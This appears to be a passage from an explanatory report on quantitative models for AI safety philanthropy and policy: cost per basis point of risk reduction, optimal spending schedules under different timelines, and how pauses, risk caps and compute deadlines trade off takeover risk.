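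Comparing research-year estimates from different sources also requires care. In the discussion of Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which covers a training programme for new researchers, a participant assumed that each additional researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of work. That gives 333 such years per $1 million, almost the same as the CAIS figure for stipends. But with a 20% annual discount rate, even an endless career starting today adds up to about five years. Assuming ten years therefore requires researchers or topics well above average, or a lower discount rate.

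### From researchers to risk

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) did estimate the effect on risk. It did so to compare AI safety with research on resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, which could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun.

Their AI calculation, adapted from earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, prices one extra researcher. They estimate the loss from an AI catastrophe in two ways, and with their weights the average is about 5.4% of humanity's long-term potential. They expect about 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes on average. The first additional researcher does 1.4 times as much good as the average one, because returns diminish, and each recruit eventually brings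 the total number of new researchers to 2.3. Multiplying these averages gives

**5.4% × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.1 basis points**

A career costs $6 million, so a basis point costs about $57 million. Converted to cost per basis point, the middle 90% of the full simulation's results runs from $10 million to $5 billion.

Most of that width comes from the effect of doubling the work, which ranges from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of 100. The cost of a career varies only about threefold. In the $20 million example, lowering the effect from 10% to 3% would raise the cost per basis point from $28 million to about $93 million, and lowering it to 0.1% would raise the cost to $2.8 billion.

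The food half of the model has two versions. One relies partly on a survey, and the other uses Sandberg's own inputs. The survey went to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight had ties to ALLFED, the organization that promotes resilient foods and ran the survey, and two were among the paper's authors. On average, respondents estimated that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg estimated 7%. For a 10% fall in world food production, the respondents' average was 13% and Sandberg's estimate was 0.03%.

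In both versions, food research is still probably more cost-effective than AI safety. For the next dollar spent on food research, the probability is 98% in the survey version and 99% in Sandberg's version. For the hundred-millionth dollar, it is 84% and 93%.

The agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share assumptions. Both use the same AI inputs, so comparing them doesn't test those inputs. Both also assume logarithmic returns, which make the value of another dollar inversely proportional to the total already spent. Less than $1 million had gone directly into preparing resilient foods, while the model evaluates AI safety at a total of $3 billion. If a doubling of spending did equal good in both fields, the next dollar would be 3,000 times as valuable in food research, and the hundred-millionth would still be 30 times as valuable. The survey version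 reports only a sixfold advantage at the hundred-millionth dollar, so the difference in total spending more than accounts for it.

Denkenberger and colleagues report that three to five of the most important inputs would all have to be at their pessimistic ends to reverse the result. However, that test varies only the food inputs and takes the AI half of the comparison as given. A reader who puts the loss from AI at 33% instead of 5.4% would find the two causes about equal at the hundred-millionth dollar.

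Short timelines have a similar effect. The survey version assumes that food research stays useful for 20 years on average. If advanced AI arrives in four years and either destroys civilization or makes it easy to produce food without sunlight, the research has about a fifth as long to be useful, and the advantage shrinks from sixfold to about 1.2-fold. The paper mentions this cutoff, but its authors think their treatment of time is unfavourable to food overall.

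*Speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food* gives a rougher estimate of about $260 million per basis point for one food project, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The survey version of the Denkenberger model implies between $50,000 and $50 million per basis point, averaged over the first $100 million spent. The two estimates don't cover the same work, but the gap between them suggests that the choice of modeller matters at least as much as the uncertainty within either model.

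### What a basis point is worth

Whether $28 million is a good price depends on what a funder would be willing to pay. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, a 2021 question on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money), asked for that number. One respondent was more interested in how people were getting their numbers than in the numbers. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* collects answers from this and a similar discussion, and the answers clustered around $1 billion per basis point. It also repeats one contributor's warning that estimates of $100 million to $1 billion were off-the-cuff and not robust.

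People did not always make clear what they were pricing. Most seem to have meant one basis point off the total risk this century. One gave a separate price for one basis point off the risk in every year of the century, which is a nearly hundredfold larger reduction.

If reducing risk by one basis point is worth $1 billion, the $20 million grant is worth making even if its effect on risk is 36 times smaller than assumed. If it is worth only $100 million, the grant is not worth making if its effect is four times smaller than assumed.

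A funder can also count only people alive today. If the catastrophe is extinction and the population is 8 billion, cutting the risk by one basis point saves 800,000 expected lives, so $28 million per basis point is $35 per life. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that AI safety costs between $16 and $12,000 per expected life saved, compared with $900 to $7,000 for leading global health charities. This method avoids forecasting the far future, but the funder still has to guess how much research reduces risk.

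#### Counting future generations

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors, released a model comparing global health, animal welfare and existential risk in one unit, roughly years of healthy human life per $1,000. Its existential-risk module assumes that a project changes the risk for only a few decades. In each run, the software draws at random whether the project works, whether a catastrophe happens and how long humanity then lasts. Most runs give a value of zero, because there was no catastrophe to prevent or the project failed to prevent one.

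The model's default settings give an AI alignment project costing billions of dollars a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If the project does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises the risk, by 30% as much as a successful project would lower it. Of 1,000 such projects, about 19 would help, 8 would do harm and 973 would change nothing. The average effect is still positive, but someone who weighs harm about eight times as heavily as an equal benefit would reject the project. The model's developers asked users not to take the defaults very seriously.

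Effects this rare are hard to estimate by simulation. Suppose a project, if it works, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In 150,000 runs, the number the model uses, the project prevents a catastrophe about three times. A single run in which the project does harm can outweigh all three if it cuts off a very long future. Rethink Priorities found that, for users who allowed for a long future, the estimated value switched between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next and stabilised only after billions of runs. A modeller who wants only the average could avoid this noise by multiplying the probabilities directly. Rethink Priorities simulates each event because it also wants to show how often the spending has no effect.

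The value of a success depends mainly on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads into space. By default the model stops counting after 1,000 years, but users can extend this. If the yearly risk of extinction after the dangerous period is 0.1%, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. If it is 0.0001%, humanity can expect to last a million years, and every basis point is worth at least 1,000 times as much. Evidence about AI programmes has almost no bearing on which of these rates is right.

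#### The 2026 estimates

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among causes with a newer model. The new model expresses disagreements about values as separate "worldviews", each with its own attitude to risk and to the distant future. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* scores the same funds under two attitudes to risk, for a donor who cares only about people and gives some weight to distant generations:

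| Fund | Expected value | Sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The sceptical version gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that the weight falls quickly, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. This turns the AI fund's score from very good to very bad. The fund's positive expected value must therefore be the small difference between a possible gain and a slightly smaller possible loss, with the loss about 25 times as large as the expected value. A slightly higher assumed chance of backfiring could make the expected value negative without any change in attitude to risk.

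The allocation also depends on how a donor combines worldviews. If a donor with $10 million is 80% confident in the sceptical view, splitting the money in proportion to confidence gives $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity. Averaging the scores, weighted by confidence, gives everything to biosecurity, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far more than 20,000.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that its figures for how much specific interventions reduce extinction risk, and for how that risk is divided among AI, biological and nuclear causes, are uncertain assumptions. So this part of the chain has not improved much since 2022. Another input, a 40% cut in the value of non-AI work to allow for AI changing the world, came from informal conversations with several people. It seems to matter less than one would expect, since raising the cut to 90% moved little money towards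 AI, partly because risk-averse worldviews still favoured other funds.

### Leverage under short and long timelines

The estimates above value each basis point equally, regardless of when AI arrives. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* drops that assumption. Besides the 2027 and 2035 worlds already described, it considers one in which AI research becomes fully automated only by the end of 2045.

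In the 2027 scenario, a current American company probably develops advanced AI first, progress afterwards is fast, and governments are about as unprepared as they are now. In the 2035 scenario, institutions have had years to adapt to AI and progress afterwards is probably slower, though China may lead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and safety researchers have had two decades to improve their understanding.

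People often argue that short timelines give more leverage because the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Its two estimators scored that future from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable). They calculated the score by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of reflection and bargaining.

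| AI research fully automated by the end of | First estimator | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two estimators' scores differ by a factor of about three to five, but both are highest for 2035. Concentration of power lowers the 2027 score most, and the greater influence of authoritarian governments lowers the 2045 score. Work aimed at 2045 would have to reduce takeover risk by 58% to 93% more than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good.

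The low scores also mean that making the future without a takeover one point better adds more value than cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%, the improvement adds 0.8 points of value. Raising that chance by one percentage point in the 2027 scenario adds 0.21 points on the first estimator's figures and 0.044 on the second's. Work that improves the future without a takeover, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, could therefore be the better purchase even if a point of improvement costs several times as much as removing a point of takeover risk. Forethought did not estimate either cost.

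For work on preventing AI takeover, Forethought concludes that leverage is probably highest if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. It suggests that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately focus on the shorter end of that range, and funders on the longer end. Money is hard to use quickly because new organizations need time to hire and train people. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour to do safety research. For work on improving the future after takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on timelines of more than ten years, because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has that long.

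These conclusions leave out how likely each scenario is, so a funder also has to multiply by each scenario's probability. Someone who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 should aim money at 2035 only if it would reduce takeover risk there by at least 1.9 to 2.3 times as much as it would in 2027. That threshold may not be hard to meet for a new training programme in December 2026, because its first graduates would have only a few months to work before the end of 2027.

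## Choosing when to spend under different timelines and alignment difficulty

A funder who knows which programmes to support still has to decide how fast to spend. Savings earn interest and can pay for more work later, but any money still unspent when AGI arrives does nothing for safety. Cook and Corlouer's model finds the best yearly spending rate for each combination of three timelines and three levels of alignment difficulty. It treats all the money for AI risk as one budget, unlike spreadsheets that evaluate one programme at a time.

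### Money, research and influence

In the model, one imaginary funder controls the whole budget. Each year the funder spends *x* on research and *y* on influence, and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence means control over how developers build AGI, whether through personal contacts or through policy. With Cook's default guesses, and money in millions of dollars, the yearly changes are:

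**change in money = r × M − x − y**

**change in research = x⁰·³ − 0.03 × R**

**change in influence = c × y⁰·² × I⁰·³ − 0.25 × I**

*M*, *R* and *I* are the current amounts of money, research and influence. The growth rate of money, *r*, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The factor *c* shrinks over time as more organizations compete to influence AI developers.

The small exponents mean returns diminish quickly. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research that year, so spreading a fixed sum over two years instead of one produces 62% more. Diminishing returns also limit what a funder gains by waiting. If the money grows 20% in a year, it buys only 5.6% more research.

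Half of research is still useful after 23 years, while influence halves in 2.8 years, for example because the company that was influenced falls behind its rivals. That favours buying influence shortly before AGI arrives. But competition makes influence more expensive over time, which favours buying it early. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

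Research and influence combine into one number, preparedness:

**S = (0.6 × R⁰·³ + 0.4 × I⁰·³)^(1 ÷ 0.3)**

The model calculates preparedness from research and influence, using the same kind of formula that GATE uses to combine tasks. Unlike GATE's, this formula has a positive exponent, so plenty of one input can partly make up for a lack of the other. A funder with 100 units of each has a preparedness of 100, compared with 18 for a funder with the same research but no influence.

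The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year depends on preparedness in that year:

**Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))**

*S*₀ is the preparedness at which success is 50% likely, and *l* is how steeply the chance rises around that point. (The technical section of the post omits the "1 ÷", but its simplified version of the model includes it.)

The best plan has the highest average *Q* over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability. A discount of 2% a year allows for other disasters that would make the work useless, so a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022. The software searches for this plan numerically and can miss it. Under the best plan, the last dollar does equal good whether it is spent on research, spent on influence or saved.

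### How the S-shaped curve affects timing

Suppose *l* is 1. Four units below the midpoint, one more unit of preparedness raises the chance of success from 1.8% to 4.7%. One unit below the midpoint, the same increase raises the chance from 27% to 50%, a gain about eight times as large. Above the midpoint, the gains shrink again.

In a hypothetical example, a funder can buy two units of preparedness now, or invest the money and buy four units later. AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after the later purchase.

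| Starting point | Buy now | Wait, AGI comes early | Wait, AGI comes late | Average if waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four units below the midpoint | 12% | 1.8% | 50% | 26% |
| One unit below the midpoint | 73% | 27% | 95% | 61% |

The badly prepared funder should wait, because buying two units now would barely help, while the better prepared funder should buy now. Timelines, interest and prices are identical in the two rows. Buying now is better for the badly prepared funder only if the chance of early arrival exceeds 79%, compared with 32% for the better prepared funder.

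Cook and Corlouer call saving when AGI is probably close a "wager" on long timelines. They found that this is only occasionally the best strategy. One such case has a median AGI date of 2030, a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately, and a low discount rate. The opposite wager, spending fast despite a 2050 median, can be worthwhile if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive.

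Because of the curve's shape, the best spending rate also depends on the funder's wealth. With ten times the default budget, the funder should spend a larger share each year because it can reach the steep part of the curve. With a tenth of the default budget, it should save first.

### Results in the nine cases

Cook and Corlouer define difficulty by the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately and by *l*, the steepness of the curve relating preparedness to the chance of success. The starting chance is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case, and *l* is 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. Reaching a 50% chance of success therefore takes about 5.5, 22 and 64 more units of preparedness. Spending $240 million a year buys about five units of research a year. The first extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by 3.9 percentage points in the easy case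 but only 0.2 in the hard case.

The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement in the chance of success over spending a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
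| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.85%) | 5–9% (1.55%) |

The post gives three different rates for the hard, long case (about 5%, 6.5% and 9%) and two for the hard case with a 2040 median (8% and 6%). These differences affect the conclusion, because longer timelines call for slower spending if the rate goes from 8% to 5%, but faster spending if it goes from 6% to 9%. The post is also inconsistent about the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, which is 14.9% in the table but around 30% in the discussion.

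In all the published figures, greater difficulty raises the best spending rate when timelines are short and lowers it when they are longer. The shape of the curve probably explains this. If alignment is easy and AGI is close, moderate spending makes success likely, so there is less reason to spend everything. If alignment is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder can let the money grow and approach the steep part of the curve later.

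The gains are relative, so if constant spending gives a 20% chance of success, a 14.9% improvement raises it to about 23%. In the hard, long case, if constant spending gives a 5% chance, the best plan adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. A funder who expects that case loses little by choosing the wrong rate. Even in the hard case with a 2040 median, raising the rate from 4% to 8% improves the chance of success by less than 6%, so the best rate is much less certain than it appears in the table.

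### A warning before AGI arrives

The nine cases assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money before it does. The chance of success is 36% better than without an alarm if the funder can spend 10% of that money over six months, and 56% better if the funder can spend 20% over a year. Surprisingly, the alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it goes off.

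People disagree about how useful last-minute money would be. There might be panic, and the important work might happen in secure laboratories closed to outsiders. But researchers would know what kind of AGI they were dealing with, and more people would want to help. Cook expected very low returns to research at that stage and set the exponent at 0.05 instead of 0.3. If AI agents can do safety research by then, his guess could be far too low.

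The economist Philip Trammell found an error in this part of the model. Because the exponents before and after the alarm differ, the value of late spending depends on the unit of money. If research spending is $800 million a year, measuring it in millions gives 800⁰·³ = 7.4 before the alarm and 800⁰·⁰⁵ = 1.4 after it, so spending before the alarm looks five times as productive. Measuring it in billions gives 0.8⁰·³ = 0.94 and 0.8⁰·⁰⁵ = 0.99, so spending after the alarm looks slightly better.

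Cook replied that this error doesn't affect the main results, because they include no spending after an alarm. He proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later returns by a constant. He later said he had not recomputed the results with a corrected approach, so the 36% and 56% gains deserve little weight.

### What better timelines are worth

If the best spending rate depends so much on timelines, a funder might pay researchers to improve the forecast before spending on anything else. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated the value of a better forecast by comparing one with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039. He estimated that if a funder goes from being nearly certain of the later date to nearly certain of the earlier one, and changes plan accordingly, the chance of success improves by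 40%. An update in the other direction improves it by 20%.

These are rounded summary figures. The detailed results are 35% and 20% in the main model, and 45% and 18% in a second model that tracks people and skills instead of money. Cook is inconsistent about which mistake is worse. In the summary figures, expecting AGI too late is the worse mistake, but in his analysis of all the cases, the gains are larger for people who are very confident in short timelines.

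Small updates in confidence barely improve the spending plan. For example, the best plans at 40% and 60% confidence in the short forecast are similar, and a plan close to the best one has almost the same chance of success.

Suppose a funder is 95% sure of the later date and a study would settle the question. The study has a 5% chance of changing the plan and bringing the 40% gain, so the expected gain is about 2%. In Cook and Corlouer's sensitivity test, 10% more money, or $400 million, improves the chance of success by 4.7%, so the study would be worth roughly $170 million to this funder. Even a careful study would be worth close to zero if it could only move the funder from 50% to 55%.

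Cook also points out that funders were spending less than even the later forecast justified, so the first step under either forecast was to spend somewhat more.

### Guessed inputs and a single funder

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His 90% ranges are correspondingly wide:

| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
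|---|---|---|
| Money for AI risk | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Current growth of that money | 20% a year | 5–40% |
| Exponent on research spending | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Exponent on influence spending | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Time for research to lose half its value | 23 years | 3.5–69 years |
| Time for influence to lose half its value | 2.8 years | 3 months–4.6 years |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |

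One rough check on the guesses is the cost per basis point they imply. With the default inputs, an extra $400 million raises the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%, which works out to about $2.7 million per basis point. That is roughly a twentieth of the $57 million that Denkenberger and colleagues estimated in the same year. Neither figure is based on measurements of how research changes the risk.

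In November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo version that varies nearly all the inputs to find a plan that does well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before and 6% after. Cook cautioned that he had used few samples. This version also allows spending after an alarm, and he thought the best rates would be higher if it didn't.

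These rates are far below most of those in the nine cases. In individual cases, the best plan does up to 39.3% better than spending a constant 4%, but when the inputs are uncertain, 4% is within the range of best constant rates. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, so there is still a modest argument for spending more. A funder who uses the table's 35% rate has to be confident about both the date and the difficulty.

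Their second model gives less clear support for faster spending. In it, a community can either build up its people, skills and trust or use them on urgent work that soon loses its value. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses up to about 3% of these resources a year on urgent work. If the median is 2030, it uses 5–10%. In every case, effort peaks after the most likely year for AGI. One reader found this counterintuitive and asked whether it counted against the model.

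#### Other donors and other researchers

Trammell thought this approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire budget. A donor with only part of it has to predict how the others will respond. If one foundation spends faster, another may decide to save more, and total spending may hardly change. Trammell reached different conclusions when he modeled this as a simple game between donors. He also thought the model contained mistakes serious enough to make its numbers unreliable. Cook accepted that the objection to assuming a single funder was fair, but thought the simplification worked well enough because donors concerned about AI share a goal.

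Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was its treatment of outside research, especially for long timelines. In the model, only the funder's spending produces research. If universities and companies do most of the research, the funder's schedule hardly matters.

Influence also can't delay AGI, since the model fixes the arrival dates. Cook and Corlouer expected funders to have little power over dates that are close, so they didn't think this assumption changed the results much. But it makes the model undervalue influence for anyone who hopes to pass a law that slows development.

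### Dickens's simpler model and its lower rates

Michael Dickens had earlier built a simpler model of the same decision. In it, a funder starts with a fixed sum and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AGI goes well if total research has passed some threshold by the time AGI arrives. The threshold and the arrival date are both uncertain, so the model uses a probability distribution for each. The uncertain threshold gives this model an S-shaped curve too, since the first dollars are unlikely to be enough and the last ones are probably unnecessary.

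With a median AGI date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. Dickens agrees with Cook and Corlouer that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but his highest rate is at the bottom of their range.

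Much of the difference probably comes from what happens to unspent money. In Dickens's model, a funder who survives the arrival of AGI can still do good with whatever is left, whereas Cook and Corlouer's model treats leftover money as worthless. Dickens first tried that assumption too, and the best plan then spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. He changed it because he worried that it made the answer trivial, because a funder with no other use for the money should obviously spend a lot. A reader suggested dividing the capital into one fund for AI safety and another for everything else, which would restore the higher spending rates for the AI safety fund.

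This disagreement depends on whether money will still matter after AGI, so evidence about safety research can't settle it. Cook has since written that money most likely won't matter then, and that faster giving therefore makes sense.

### How the inputs compare with events

The estimate of starting money was the first to prove wrong. It relied on $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days later. Daily Maverick's *Bankman-Fried’s Assets Plummet From $16 Billion to Zero in Days* (2022) reported that his entire fortune was gone.

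If the money for AI risk fell in proportion, about $1.9 billion of the $4 billion remained. In the model's sensitivity test, halving the money lowers the chance of success by 31%. That loss is larger than the gain from replacing constant spending with a perfect schedule in any case with a 2040 or 2050 median.

The 20% annual growth rate was wrong too. Cook based it on the community's growth since 2015, when the community had about $10 billion. Without Bankman-Fried's money, that growth was about 6% a year. Cook and Corlouer had tested 5% as a highly pessimistic case, and the best spending rate was lower but still above what funders were spending. Their main advice therefore still holds, although the spending rates in the nine cases do not. Investments also can't lose money in the main model, though they can in the Monte Carlo version.

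Timelines moved in the opposite direction. The 2040 median came from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users. In 2026 its median for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI that can replace a company's research staff even sooner, in 2027. The shortest timeline in the model had a median eight years away in 2022, but as of December 2026 a 2030 median is only about four years away, so none of the nine cases describes the choice funders now face.

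Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's main funder, has increased its spending sharply. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One reason it gives is shorter timelines. Another is that it expects new donors and wants organizations to be large enough to use those donors' money well. It does not cite the spending model. A billion dollars would have been a quarter of the total budget that Cook and Corlouer assumed in 2022, although funders' wealth has changed since then.

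Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its impact is now staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* makes the same point, arguing that finding people to start missing projects takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications. In the model, a funder can multiply its spending overnight, and the only penalty is diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer suggested making each year's returns depend on earlier spending, so that gradual growth works better than a sudden jump. With that change, a funder who expected to spend heavily in 2028 would have a reason to hire grantmakers in 2026, even if the best projects were not ready yet.

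## Comparing pauses, risk caps and compute quotas

Cook and Corlouer's funder can't change when AGI arrives, but a government can by ordering a pause, capping the risk companies may take, or setting quotas for their use of computing power. Modeling these interventions requires calculating how the pace of development affects the chance of catastrophe, including the harm that delay can do.

### What a year of delay saves and costs

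In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) used rough numbers to compare the risks that delaying superintelligent AI would remove and add. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Delay also prolongs exposure to asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats, which an aligned superintelligence could remove. By the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, these threats add about 0.003% of existential risk a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

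Other new technologies narrow the gap. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers total about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concluded that faster AI development might lower the total risk if these other dangers exceed the risk from AI or are growing. But a decision about a one-year delay depends on yearly rates. Spread evenly, 8% a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, a twelfth of the risk McAleese expects a year of research to remove.

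The one-point gain is a guess, and McAleese considered an error of up to a factor of ten acceptable. An estimate that rough is good enough for a comparison with asteroids and nuclear war. But if a year of research reduces the risk by only 0.1 points, the benefit of delay barely exceeds the risk from other technologies.

McAleese counts only existential risks, and so leaves out the benefits that people miss while they wait. How much those benefits matter depends on whose interests are counted. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the interests of people who already exist. Delay does a lot of harm to them as a group, because some of them die every year before they can benefit.

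About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. For a rough calculation, suppose, as an extreme case, that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths and a misaligned one would kill everyone. If the risk of misalignment is 50%, a year's delay reduces expected deaths among people alive today only if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would accept the delay for any reduction larger than the roughly 0.08 points of risk that other dangers add during that year. McAleese's figure of one point a year exceeds both thresholds, while a reduction of 0.2 points would exceed only the second.

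Bostrom's model also divides development into phases, and a pause in a later phase can be worth more because stronger AI may make safety research more productive. One of the main questions in Gan's model of risk caps and deadlines is whether to pause early or late.

### Hazard from time and hazard from progress

Following Bostrom, Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, while step hazard builds up with every gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. Slower development adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

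Suppose a company's current model carries a hazard of 0.5% a month, and training its successor adds 20% no matter when the company does it. The hazards add up to 23% if the company trains the successor after six months, and 26% if it waits a year. The longer wait is worthwhile only if six more months of safety research cut the hazard from training the successor by more than three percentage points.

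If the hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% probability therefore corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and a 40% probability to about 0.51.

The model covers the takeoff from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 to 1 over this period. Total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. A share *x* goes to capability research, a share *s* goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. With Gan's chosen values, the monthly changes and the hazard rate are:

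**change in F = θ × 10^F × √(x × K)**

**change in S = a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 0.05))**

**hazard rate = (h(F) + k(F) × change in F) × e^(−S)**

The constant θ makes a full-speed takeoff last 18 months. The factor 10^*F* represents AI doing AI research. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very fast. The upper half of the capability range takes up the last three months and contains three quarters of the full-speed hazard.

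*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard from every later model. Half of a company's normal learning comes from studying the models it has deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so putting all compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

The functions *h* and *k* give the state hazard and the step hazard before any safety research. The main unknown is the productivity of safety research, *a*, which is scaled so that the value Gan fitted to the scenario is 1. A regulator has to write the rules without knowing the true value of *a*.

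### The judgments behind the scenario

The 18 months, the 75% and the 40% come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the group drew up in about a week in the summer of 2026. In the example, outside assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. They also judge that safety-case regulation could lower the chance to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Under this regulation, outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's operations and the government sets a limit. No measurement supports these numbers. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

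The group translated the 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three leading companies, which is consistent with an 18-month takeoff. If regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the average would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

Gan used the 40% to estimate how productive safety research is, assuming that safety-case regulation has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. During the pause, compute stays constant and safety research continues at its usual share. For the risk to fall from 75% to 40%, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The 8.3% therefore depends on the AI Futures group's 40%, which was a guess about risk limits rather than a pause.

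The deadline comes from the same proposals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much Chinese progress relies on copying American models and algorithms. In Gan's model, each level of capability must therefore arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

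The risk cap is a combined hazard rate of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Gan chose it so that a company that slows down only when it reaches the cap uses exactly the year the deadline allows.

### Whether a cap and a deadline are compatible

Without any safety research, the most capable AI in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the cap. At that rate, a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average. To meet the cap, safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times before takeoff ends.

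If all compute goes to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months and 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months. Development may last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12-month delay. Less productive research takes proportionally longer, so at 0.57 of the assumed productivity (17.2 ÷ 30), it takes all 30 months. Below that, no rule can meet both the cap and the deadline.

Productivity above 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the AI and ignores step hazard. But 0.57 is still a useful break-even value, because it turns a dispute about treaties and quotas into a question about how fast safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

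Gan got 0.57 with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, as well as with the disputed 75%, but the cap tightened along with the risk, from 0.0492 a month at 75% to 0.0102 at 25%. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the regulator kept the original cap, the same calculation would give about 0.35. A government that sets a cap and then learns that AI is less dangerous than it feared can therefore keep its promises with much weaker research.

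A monthly cap can also leave the total risk high. A hazard rate of 0.0492 per month adds up over 30 months to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Companies that comply could end up with a much lower risk, but the cap doesn't ensure it.

### Learning first, then catching up

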